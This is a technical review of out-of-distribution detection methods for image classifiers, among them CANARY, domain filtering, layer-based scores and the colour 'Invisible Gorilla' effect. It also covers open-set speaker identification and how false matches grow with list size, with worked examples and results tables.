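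Varying only the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost. If a dog and a cat have the same features, every last layer gives them the same answer. An ensemble of complete networks has a better chance, because each network computes its own features and might retain different details. But training an ensemble to tell cats from trucks doesn't require any member to separate dogs from cats, so they can all classify a dog as a cat.

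Li and colleagues also object more generally that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same as the chance that an input is OOD. As valid data accumulate, the plausible parameters narrow to a single setting and epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even for OOD inputs, although those inputs are no less common than before. They illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a ResNet-18. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a non-Bayesian layer.

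In a common approximation for two classes, uncertainty about the parameters reduces a logit gap of m to m/√(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the gap across plausible parameters. Suppose m is 4 for both a valid and an OOD input, and v is inversely proportional to the amount of training data.

| Training examples | Variance, valid → OOD | Confidence, valid → OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 → 16 | 92.4% → 81.5% |
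| 10,000 | 0.04 → 0.16 | 98.1% → 98.0% |

The two confidences become almost equal, so small differences in m between inputs would outweigh the effect of parameter uncertainty. But the OOD input's variance is still four times the valid input's, so a score that used the variance directly could rank them as well as before. The argument shows that epistemic uncertainty is not a probability of being OOD, but not that it becomes useless for ranking.

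Two experiments suggest accounting for parameter uncertainty can help. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on digits and small photographs. The Bayesian scores did better with 5,000 training examples or fewer, as we would expect if parameter uncertainty matters most when data are scarce. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports better detection from the frozen features of DINOv3, a large pretrained network, with no loss of accuracy. Its method varies only the last layer, so the gain must come from information already in the features.

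### The Invisible Gorilla effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors usually detected an unexpected object more easily when its colour resembled that of the region the classifier relied on. People showed a similar pattern in a well-known psychology experiment: while counting basketball passes between players in white shirts, they often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

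The main tests used networks trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, from 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The OOD photographs had ink marks or colour charts beside the lesion. These photographs still have a correct diagnosis, but purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by 9. Lesions are reddish brown, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

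The researchers tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 settings in total, on seven benchmarks and three network architectures. Most methods did worse on objects whose colour differed from that of the region of interest. In the lesion tests with a ResNet-18, methods based on features from anywhere in the network lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average, while methods based on the output or the last feature layer lost 1.5 points.

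The red-ink result rests on only 22 photographs. Across hundreds of examples with colour charts, the effect on the Mahalanobis distance was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.967 for charts in lesion-like colours and 0.954 for the others. The researchers also chose the best settings separately for each kind of object. With some choices of layer, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

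Photographs with red charts might differ from those with blue charts in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues changed only the colour of the charts. Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. The changes are small, but they show that colour itself affects the AUROC.

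Networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, detected bright squares added to the image better than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on which image features the classifier learned to use, since the same kinds of square produced opposite results.

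The proposed explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to deviations in the directions where valid features vary most. In the lesion networks, these directions also tended to distinguish ink colours (the rank correlation was 0.47), so a large change of colour can add little to the score. Li and colleagues found a related problem in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions equally, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved, even though the description of valid features became less accurate.

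Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. The second, projection, removes the five feature directions that best separate lesion-like colours from other colours. They chose these directions using the colour charts, then tested the method on ink. The table gives the AUROC for three scores, including XOOD-M, another feature-based method.

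| Score | Remedy | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | None | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| Mahalanobis | Strong colour jitter | 0.873 | 0.752 |
| Mahalanobis | Projection | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| MSP | None | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| MSP | Strong colour jitter | 0.584 | 0.717 |
| XOOD-M | None | 0.808 | 0.639 |
| XOOD-M | Projection | 0.685 | 0.610 |

Strong jitter improved the Mahalanobis distance for all colours but left most of the gap between colours. It also made MSP worse on red ink and lowered the classifier's accuracy on valid images by 5.5 points. Projection nearly closed the gap for the Mahalanobis distance, so the features contained evidence of the other inks that the original score had missed. But projection harmed XOOD-M. Removing ten directions instead of five also lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the others.

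It is a little puzzling that projection works. If the only problem were that the Mahalanobis distance gives too little weight to colour, removing the colour directions should make detection worse. Perhaps the ink moved some features closer to a class average in those directions, which offset the evidence of the ink in other directions.

There is no general rule about which directions to remove. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* did nearly the opposite, keeping the directions with the most variation. This improved the performance of the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, by a measure that combines detection with a penalty for wrong answers. Anthony and colleagues needed examples of coloured objects to choose their directions, so their method is most useful when engineers already know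 what kind of change to expect.

### The case for standard detectors

Standard scores work well on many benchmarks. Balachandran tested four networks on 18 pairs of datasets in which the OOD images came from a clearly different source. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances had an AUROC between 0.75 and 1.00. In a separate test, the Mahalanobis distance separated street numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.999, the same as a supervised probe.

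Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. Balachandran investigated an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned office documents and found that the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data. The same detector reached 0.911 on networks retrained without memos.

Standard scores are also quick to compute. MSP requires only the probabilities the classifier has already computed. Anthony and colleagues measured 12 milliseconds to classify one image and compute its Mahalanobis distance, and 2 more for projection. A detector that used a diffusion model to reconstruct the image took 4.8 seconds, nearly 400 times as long. That detector was the only one of the 40 methods that lost no AUROC for dissimilar colours in any of the three lesion tests.

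Whether a detector should measure label uncertainty depends on its purpose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that engineers should judge a safety monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, not by how well it identifies OOD inputs. By that standard, rejecting a confusing valid photograph can be correct, and so can accepting a painted cat that the classifier labels correctly. Accepting the striped textures is still a failure, because every label the classifier gives them is wrong.

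*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* supports using simple scores for this purpose. It compared 22 scores and found that those based on class probabilities, including MSP, were the best at identifying mistakes on valid images. For OOD images close to the training data, the energy score and the largest logit were consistently among the best on convolutional networks. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as images grew less similar to the training data. The pattern was different for vision transformers.

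An engineer who doesn't know which inputs will arrive therefore can't choose a score by its average benchmark result alone. A score that takes little compute is still worth using if it catches some errors, but a high AUROC on street numbers is weak evidence of how well the score will handle an unseen type of tissue or a black ink mark.

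## What can detect inputs that the standard scores miss?

A detector can recover unread information from the features the classifier already computes, as a distance score does for the toy network's sheepskin rug. To recover lost information, such as the difference between the toy network's dog and a cat, a detector needs a second network or an earlier layer of the classifier, where some of that information may remain. The methods below judge one input at a time, unlike tests that compare a whole batch with the training data.

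### Using the directions that MSP ignores

MSP reduces all of an input's features to one number. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes to the features affect MSP along one direction, which varies from input to input, and have almost no effect along the other 767. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents CANARY, a detector designed to add evidence from those 767 directions. It is meant to rank a classifier's correct answers above its wrong ones, as selective classification requires.

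CANARY works in four steps:

1. Take the training images that the classifier labels correctly and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. Remove those directions from every feature vector. What remains, the residual, has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
2. Store the residuals by class. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual in its predicted class.
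3. Convert the distance into a percentile, s_r, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert MSP into a percentile too, s_m, the share with a lower MSP. Low values are suspicious in both cases.
4. Combine the two percentiles, with a weight w on MSP, and reject the images with the lowest scores first:

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

Suppose w is 0.8. One image has an MSP percentile of 0.9 but a residual percentile of 0.02, so its score is 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.87. A second image is at 0.5 on both and scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. CANARY therefore rejects the first image before the second, although MSP alone would do the reverse. The first image scores lower because the logarithm penalises very small percentiles heavily. A plain weighted average would give the images 0.72 and 0.50, so it would reject the second one first, as MSP does.

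The order in which CANARY rejects the two images also depends on the weight w. With w at 0.95, the first image scores about −0.30 and CANARY keeps it longer than the second. Shin and Kim choose w using only valid images, picking the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

CANARY was compared with MSP on five ImageNet classifiers, each under 77 conditions: 15 types of corruption at five strengths, a set of difficult natural photographs called ImageNet-A, and a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions called ImageNet-R. The main measure was excess selective risk, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, minus the lowest average possible for a classifier with the same accuracy. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 comparisons. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

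The gains are small, as three of the five networks show:

| Network | AUROC of MSP on valid images | Weight on MSP | AUROC under shift, MSP → CANARY | Excess selective risk, MSP → CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.854 → 0.855 | 5.8% → 5.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.853 → 0.858 | 6.1% → 5.7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.832 → 0.841 | 8.8% → 7.8% |

AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. CANARY helped most where MSP had the lowest AUROC, and Shin and Kim found the same pattern in two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the higher MSP AUROC gained 0.08 points under shift, and the other gained 0.42. An engineer can therefore estimate the benefit in advance from MSP's AUROC on valid images, though nine ImageNet networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

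CANARY doesn't always improve much on MSP, even when MSP performs poorly on the shifted images. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's AUROC was 0.554 with MSP, close to guessing, and 0.556 with CANARY. Most of the confident mistakes on those photographs evidently have little detectable effect on the residual.

CANARY is more reliable than the other methods. The closest competitor, SIRC, combines MSP with the overall size of a residual instead of comparing the residual with examples of the predicted class. SIRC matched or improved on MSP in 289 of the 385 comparisons, and in the worst case its AUROC was 0.039 lower than MSP's.

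The benefit of removing the main directions is less clear. Shin and Kim argue that distances in those directions mostly repeat what MSP already measures, which is how clearly the input belongs to its class. But when they varied the share of directions removed from 0 to 90%, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most about 0.002. The combination with MSP seems to cancel most of the repetition by itself. Removing the directions does at least make the stored residuals smaller.

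CANARY can't detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class in every direction, such as the toy network's dog. Also, every test image belonged to one of the classifier's classes, so the results don't show how well CANARY would reject an object that belongs to none of them.

### Checking the domain with a second model

If a colon-tissue classifier has lost the information that separates its slides from street scenes, another network may still have it. Yang, Kar and colleagues, whose theorem predicts this loss, propose a filter based on a frozen DINOv2, so training on a single domain can't erase anything from its features.

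A filter can use DINOv2's features to reject out-of-domain images before an ordinary detector runs. It measures the nearest-neighbour distance between a new image and the training images, with k set to 50, and rejects the image if that distance is greater than the threshold that 99% of the training images fall within. The detector then uses the classifier's own features to check the remaining images for unseen classes.

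Both stages are necessary because DINOv2 and the classifier have opposite weaknesses. On its own, DINOv2 has an FPR@95 of 0.9% out of domain but 79.7% in domain. (FPR@95 here is again probably the share of valid images wrongly flagged.) The table gives average results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 over ten single-domain datasets. ReAct is a detector that caps unusually large features before computing the logits.

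| Second-stage detector | In-domain, without → with filter | Out-of-domain, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 64.4% → 64.3% | 25.8% → 2.5% |
| ReAct | 71.9% → 72.3% | 47.7% → 4.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% → 60.0% | 16.2% → 11.8% |

The filter removed most out-of-domain errors for two of the three detectors. It helped less with the third, the Mahalanobis distance, which is odd because a strict filter would reject the same images whichever detector came next. The researchers merged the two stages into one score, which may have ranked some valid images with very large distances above some of the rejected images.

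DINOv2 might succeed only because its training data included images like the OOD ones. To test this, Yang, Kar and colleagues used chest X-rays as OOD inputs for the colon classifier, assuming that DINOv2 had not been trained on either kind of image. Combined with ReAct, the filter lowered FPR@95 on the X-rays from 41.0% to 0.4%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of domains.

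The filter did much worse on the rock photographs. Some training images in that set are outliers, including one of a marble countertop, so the distance threshold had to rise to about 1.78 to accept 99% of the training images, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. With the nearest-neighbour detector, the out-of-domain FPR@95 was 52.5%, and it fell to 27.9% when the filter accepted only 98% of training images. DINOv2's distance without a fixed threshold had a rate of 6.6% on the same data, so its features contained the information needed to detect these inputs, but the filter's threshold discarded much of it.

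With a stricter threshold, the filter should reject more valid images, about 1% at the 99% setting and 2% at the 98% setting. The method also assumes that no valid input comes from outside the domain. The filter might reject a slide from a new scanner because it looks unusual, even when the classifier would label it correctly.

Unseen classes within the domain remain the larger problem. The filter barely changed the error rates on them, which stayed at 60% or more for all three detectors. A new type of colon tissue still looks like colon tissue, so it passes the filter. Detecting it then depends on the classifier's own features, which may not distinguish it from the known types.

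The filter's success also doesn't prove that the classifier had lost the domain information, since the Mahalanobis distance had already detected much of it in the classifier's own features. A second model can make up for a poor score as well as for poor features, but when a better score is enough, using one takes less work than adding a second model.

### Reading earlier layers

A detector can also use the classifier's earlier layers. Information lost at one layer can't return at a later one, so the full activations of an early layer contain at least as much evidence of a shift as the final features do. The input pixels contain at least as much as any layer, but the evidence that earlier layers preserve may be hard to extract.

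In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues averaged the activations in each channel of a layer and trained a one-class model on these averages. Such a model learns a boundary around valid examples without seeing any others. They repeated this for every layer and kept the one that best detected a sample OOD dataset. For a ResNet trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, the chosen layer lowered FPR@95 on shrunken ImageNet photographs to 7.9%, from 36.2% with MSP. On images of street numbers, it lowered FPR@95 from 21.2% to 4.4%.

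Choosing the layer is the difficult part, because the best layer can depend on the inputs to be detected. Abdelzad and colleagues found that using any of four OOD datasets to choose a layer of their ResNet led to the same choice. But *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that in another network trained on CIFAR-10, the fifth layer was best for street numbers and the last layer was best for LSUN, a set of scene photographs, so a layer chosen with one OOD dataset could do much worse on another. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) found no layer that was always best for satellite images, and *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that the useful depth varied with the type of medical image.

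Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much detection could improve if the best layer were known. They computed an energy score at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then used the test answers to pick the best layer for each OOD dataset. This raised the average AUROC from 0.876 to 0.903 on near-OOD images and from 0.912 to 0.960 on far-OOD images, compared with the usual energy score from the logits. A real detector couldn't choose a layer this way because it wouldn't have the test answers. When they combined all the layers without those answers, the best of three methods reached only 0.851 on near-OOD images and 0.890 on far-OOD images, worse than using the logits alone.

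Simple combinations of scores can still work. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) computes each class's average features at several layers, then measures how similar the direction of an input's features is to that of the nearest class average at each layer. The mean of these similarities had an AUROC of 0.950 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.908 for MSP. With ImageNet, the method beat ReAct on ResNet-50, but on RegNet its AUROC was 3.5 points lower than ReAct's.

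The type of network makes a large difference too. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) examined seven families of pretrained networks and found that early layers were mostly weak detectors on their own. Averaging the confidence from the last layer and a few chosen earlier ones improved detection most for CLIP and barely changed it for vision transformers trained with class labels. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", and researchers can make the same comparison at any layer.

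Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the layers without OOD data by picking the set whose average confidences on valid images were most concentrated. For a CLIP model based on ViT-B/16, this lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. The rate fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a collection of scenes.

A more recent method, Voyager, chooses the layers separately for each image. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) train a small network, the router, to use an image's features to pick a set of layers. The router needs examples of unfamiliar images during training, so they collect photographs from Wikimedia Commons for words at least two links from every class name in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The final score still comes from CLIP's confidence at the chosen layers, and the web photographs are used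 only in training.

With ImageNet as the valid data, Voyager's average FPR@95 was 18.9%, compared with about 33.5% for the best fixed set of layers. Training with artificial outliers made from valid images, instead of web photographs, raised the rate to about 27%, which erased more than half of the improvement. Real examples of unfamiliar images therefore appear to matter about as much as the ability to choose layers, although the paper gives more credit to the router than to the choice of training images.

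### Following an input from layer to layer

Two inputs can have similar final features but reach them by different routes. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, use the route as extra evidence. They average the activations of each class's training images at every layer to get a typical route for the class. For a new image, they subtract the route of the class suggested by its final features, which leaves the image's deviation r at each layer. A small network trained on valid images then predicts each deviation from the one before it. The surprise score adds up the errors of these predictions:

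D = Σ_l Σ_d (r_{l+1,d} − r̂_{l+1,d})² / σ²_{l,d}.

Here l is the layer, d is the dimension, r̂ is the prediction and σ² is the average squared error on valid images. If σ² is 0.04, a prediction off by 0.2 adds 1 to the score, and one off by 0.6 adds 9. The detector combines D with a standard score from the final layer, giving a weight of 0.3 to the part of D that the standard score doesn't predict.

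The tests covered 38 networks on several benchmarks. Excluding the digit benchmark, where detection was already nearly perfect, left 152 comparisons. Adding the surprise score to Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales all feature vectors to the same length, lowered FPR@95 in 131 of them. These included every CIFAR comparison but only 55 of the 76 with ImageNet data.

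| Final-layer score | FPR@95 on near-OOD images, alone → with surprise | FPR@95 on far-OOD images, alone → with surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% → 40.8% | 24.8% → 19.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 38.0% | 24.1% → 13.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 51.9% → 46.6% | 29.2% → 18.5% |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2% → 45.5% | 22.4% → 18.6% |

Detection improves less for near-OOD images because they tend to follow the route of a known class. A dog image that a network classifies as a cat may activate fur, leg and tail detectors in the same order as a cat image, so its route looks normal. Even with the best combination in the table, a threshold that accepts 95% of valid images would accept 38% of near-OOD images.

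Some of the benefit probably comes from reading more layers, whatever their order. The surprise score added least to X-Mahalanobis, which already pools several layers. It also worked consistently when the researchers rearranged the layers in a fixed order. Earlier layers were easier to predict from later ones than the reverse, so the researchers don't interpret the route as a process over time.

Another attempt to monitor activations was much less stable. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trains a monitor to predict a ResNet-50's mistakes. The method treats the activations at five points in the network as signals and breaks them into frequencies and other patterns. On CIFAR-10, the monitor's AUROC averaged 0.79 over three training runs that were planned to differ only in their random starting point, but the individual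 results were 0.50 (no better than guessing), 0.91 and 0.96. On a ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.52.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper's central measurement, the change in frequencies between consecutive layers, was only 1.9% higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, and in one test the monitor scored higher without the component that uses this measurement. MSP had an AUROC of only 0.505 at identifying the same mistakes, whereas Shin and Kim measured at least 0.848 for every network they tested on valid images. Such a weak baseline may reflect something unusual in the set-up. The mistakes used to train and test the monitor all came from the CIFAR-10 validation set, so any overlap would inflate the two high scores.

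The methods also differ in what an engineer has to supply. The requirements below are the ones the papers report for their own test systems, so they are only a rough guide to what other systems need.

| Method | Data needed | Extra cost | Inputs likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | Labelled training and validation images | About 0.6 GB of stored residuals for ImageNet and 50 microseconds per image | Those typical of a wrong class in every feature direction |
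| Domain filtering | Training images and a broadly pretrained network | Running a second network on every image | Unseen classes from the same domain |
| One-class model on an early layer | Training images, plus an OOD set for choosing the layer | A few minutes of training | Those that stand out only in other layers |
| Prototype fusion | A small labelled set of valid images | Storing class averages for each layer | Those close to a class average in most layers |
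| Voyager | A few labelled images per class, plus web images | About two minutes of training and under 1 GB of memory | Those with high confidence in the chosen layers |
| Surprise score | Labelled training images | About 0.3 milliseconds and 36–82 MB per image | Those that follow a known class's route |
| Spectral monitor | Labelled mistakes, including on shifted and adversarial images | 1.3 million parameters, about 5% of ResNet-50's | Hard to predict, as it varies between training runs |

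## How does the problem appear in speaker identification?

Unfamiliar voices are routine in speaker identification. Guests talk to smart speakers, and when a bank compares callers with a list of known fraudsters, most callers aren't on it. A stranger's recording is still ordinary human speech, so it may differ from familiar recordings only in whose voice it is.

### Matching a voice to a list

An embedding network learns from recordings of many people to place recordings of the same voice close together and different voices far apart. It can then compare voices that were not in its training data, so a system such as *HyVox* can enrol new people without retraining.

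Systems usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and a system had enrolled Ana at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1).

| Recording | Embedding | Similarity to Ana | Similarity to Ben | Closed-set answer | Open-set answer, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
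| Ana | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | Ana | Ana |
| First stranger | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.60 | −0.80 | Ana | Unknown |
| Second stranger | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | Ana | Ana |

A closed-set system is designed only for speakers on its list. It always returns the best match, so it misidentifies every stranger as one of them. The open-set system's threshold excludes the first stranger but not the second, whose recording is more similar to Ana's stored embedding than Ana's own new recording is.

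As with images, the information that distinguishes the two voices may be lost from the embedding or unread by the similarity score.

In speaker identification, choosing among enrolled people is easier than rejecting strangers. In *Experiments on Open-Set Speaker Identification with Discriminatively Trained Neural Networks*, Imoscopi, Grancharov and colleagues (2019) tested lists of 100 to 700 enrolled people. On every list, their multi-class network picked the right person for more than 99.8% of recordings from enrolled speakers. But when it also had to reject strangers, its equal error rate rose from 1.43% on the shortest list to 3.04% on the longest. They explain that a longer list fills more of the feature space, so a stranger is more likely to fall close to an enrolled speaker.

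### The list-size calculation

Suppose a system wrongly matches a stranger to any one enrolled person with probability p. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the stranger matches at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk grows quickly:

| People enrolled | Chance that a stranger matches someone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
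| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |

Bringing the risk on a list of 5,000 back down to 1% would require a false-match rate of about 2 in a million, which is fifty times lower. A stricter threshold can achieve this, but it also rejects more enrolled people.

Real comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same recording of the stranger. In an extreme case, one recording in 10,000 might match everyone on the list and the rest match no one. The risk would then be 0.01% however long the list was. At the other extreme, if no recording matched more than one person, the risk on a list of 5,000 would be 5,000 × 0.0001 = 50%. The 39% calculated by assuming independence lies between these limits.

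Shared equipment is one cause of dependence. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* that recordings from the same or similar sessions have more similar embeddings, because the embeddings reflect the recording channel. A stranger on a conference phone can therefore score higher against everyone who enrolled through that phone.

Some pairs of voices are also much easier to confuse than others. In *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest match to a target speaker in increasingly large groups of other people. Extrapolating from groups of up to 1,000, they estimate that a system with an average false-match rate of about 1% could accept the closest of 100,000 speakers about half the time. If every pair of voices had the same 1% rate, the system would accept that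 speaker only about 1% of the time.

A false-match rate measured on random pairs may also underestimate the rate among a system's actual users. *OPENFEAT* (K C, Tan and colleagues, 2022) found that in data from Amazon's voice assistant, the average similarity between recordings was about 10% higher within a household than with recordings from outside it.

### Measured effects of list size and duration

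In *VoxWatch*, Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) measured the effect directly with interview recordings of celebrities. They used 30 seconds of speech to enrol each person and 5 seconds for each test. With its threshold set to miss 5% of enrolled speakers, a ResNet-34 accepted 2.4% of strangers' recordings when the list held 50 people and 16.1% when it held 500. Starting from 2.4%, the independence formula overstates the increase, predicting 21.6% for the longer list. The comparison is rough because the threshold may have differed slightly between the lists.

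Better models reduce the problem considerably. A larger network, ResNet-124, accepted only 3.7% of strangers' recordings with a list of 1,210, and adjusting its scores for recording quality lowered this to 2.9%. Averaging the scores of two networks cut false acceptances by 44% compared with the better one alone, but the combined error rate still rose with list size about as steeply as before.

*VoxBlink2* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used even longer lists. The table shows the share of recordings from enrolled speakers that its baseline system accepted and named correctly.

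| People enrolled | Recordings per person | No rejection | 1% of strangers accepted | 0.1% of strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 98.1% | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| 60 | 5 | 99.1% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 600 | 1 | 94.4% | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| 600 | 5 | 98.2% | 94.9% | 91.6% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 88.1% | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| 6,000 | 5 | 96.7% | 87.1% | 24.9% |

Enrolling people with more recordings offsets much of the effect of a longer list, except at the strictest threshold on the longest list. Labeling errors might explain part of that exception. If just over 0.1% of the "strangers'" recordings actually came from enrolled people, the threshold would have to be high enough to reject genuine matches. The test data came from a cleaned version of VoxBlink, and a manual check of 50 speakers had found the original to be 72% accurate.

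More recent work reports much lower error rates, at least on easier tests. In *SpeakerRPL v2*, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a pretrained model with a few recordings and combined several models, which lowered the equal error rate on a new open-set test from 1.28% to 0.09%. But results on one set of strangers may not carry over to another. *MCE 2018* (2019), a report on a competition to detect listed speakers, found that most teams had over-fitted to the training set and did worse on newly added background speakers.

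Short recordings make identification harder. In the tests by Peri and colleagues, performance improved as the enrolment and test recordings got longer, but extending them beyond about 30 seconds made little difference. Conversations rarely provide that much uninterrupted speech. For *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) built artificial meetings in which the segments to identify averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds in common verification tests.

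Their system had a list of the enrolled people at each meeting. At a threshold that accepted 1% of strangers' segments, it correctly named 93.0% of segments from enrolled speakers. Combining each segment with up to three similar ones, apparently from the same speaker, raised this to 94.2%. At a threshold that accepted 0.5% of strangers' segments, giving a whole group of segments one name lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 81.8%, because some groups contained more than one person's speech.

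### Evidence in the other scores

An open-set system normally compares a stranger's voice with every speaker on its list but uses only the highest similarity score. Heo and colleagues show that the other scores contain useful information.

A genuine recording usually scores high against one person and low against the rest, while a stranger who matches because of shared equipment tends to score high against several people. The new method therefore subtracts a penalty equal to half the gap between the upper and lower ends of the other scores. If Ana's recording scores 0.70 against her own enrolment and between 0.05 and 0.15 against other people, the penalty is 0.05 and her final score is 0.65. If a stranger scores 0.72 against Ana's enrolment and between 0.05 and 0.45 against the others, the penalty is 0.20 and the final score is 0.52.

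A second penalty depends on how much the pattern of scores differs from that of Ana's enrolment recordings. If Ana's enrolment sounds a little like Ben's and nothing like Carla's, a new recording of Ana should have a similar pattern. A stranger's recording may resemble Carla's more than Ben's, even if it matches Ana's closely. The comparison ignores uniform shifts and rescaling, so a change that affects all the scores equally doesn't count against the speaker.

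The researchers tested both penalties without telling the system who was at each meeting. When the system accepted 1% of strangers' segments, it correctly named 91.1% of enrolled speakers' segments in artificial meetings, up from 87.9%, and 85.3% in real Korean ones, up from 81.6%. The gain was about two points with 30 people enrolled, but with ten the method did slightly worse than the original score, evidently because ten people provide too few other scores to reveal a reliable pattern.

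A more obvious way to use the list of enrolled people did much worse. A standard correction subtracts each person's average similarity to a set of other speakers from their score, then divides by the spread of those similarities. When the researchers used the other enrolled people as that set, accuracy in the Korean meetings fell from 81.6% to 41.7%. People who had enrolled in the same session had high average similarities because they shared a channel, so the correction lowered their scores in other sessions too. With an outside set of speakers, the correction raised accuracy to 85.3%.

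### When uncertainty estimates mislead

Some speaker models estimate how reliable each part of a recording is. They divide it into short frames and compute a feature value z_t and a precision L_t for each frame t, where precision is the inverse of the estimated variance. Leaving out a small fixed term, the combined value is

φ = Σ_t L_t z_t / Σ_t L_t.

Suppose a clear frame has a value of 1 and a precision of 9, while a noisy frame has a value of 3 and a precision of 1. The weighted average is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 1.2, which is much closer to the clear frame's value than the plain average of 2 is.

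No one labels the unreliable frames during training, so the network learns its precisions indirectly, from how difficult the training recordings are to classify. These estimates can therefore depend on the noise, echo and equipment in the training data. The network may give too much weight to frames distorted by a new microphone if the distortion doesn't resemble anything it learned to assign low precision.

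In *Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling*, Li, Xiao and Lee (2026) trained uncertainty-aware speaker models on VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity recordings. On the related VoxCeleb1 set, recordings with higher estimated uncertainty were generally harder to tell apart by speaker, as intended. The distribution of uncertainty was noticeably different on CN-Celeb, a set of Chinese celebrity recordings.

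They also measured the minimum detection cost, which here is the lowest value of

miss rate + 99 × false-match rate

over all possible thresholds. A system that misses 40% of true matches and makes 0.1% false matches has a cost of about 0.50, while one that rejects everyone has a cost of 1. This measure gives false matches much more weight than the equal error rate does, so it is more relevant to long lists. The table shows the results for the version that did best overall. The adjusted similarity score takes the estimated uncertainty into account.

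| Model | Similarity score | VoxCeleb1 equal error rate | CN-Celeb equal error rate | CN-Celeb detection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without uncertainty | Ordinary | 0.96% | 12.58% | 0.573 |
| With uncertainty | Ordinary | 0.86% | 12.27% | 0.550 |
| With uncertainty | Adjusted | 0.74% | 10.56% | 0.624 |
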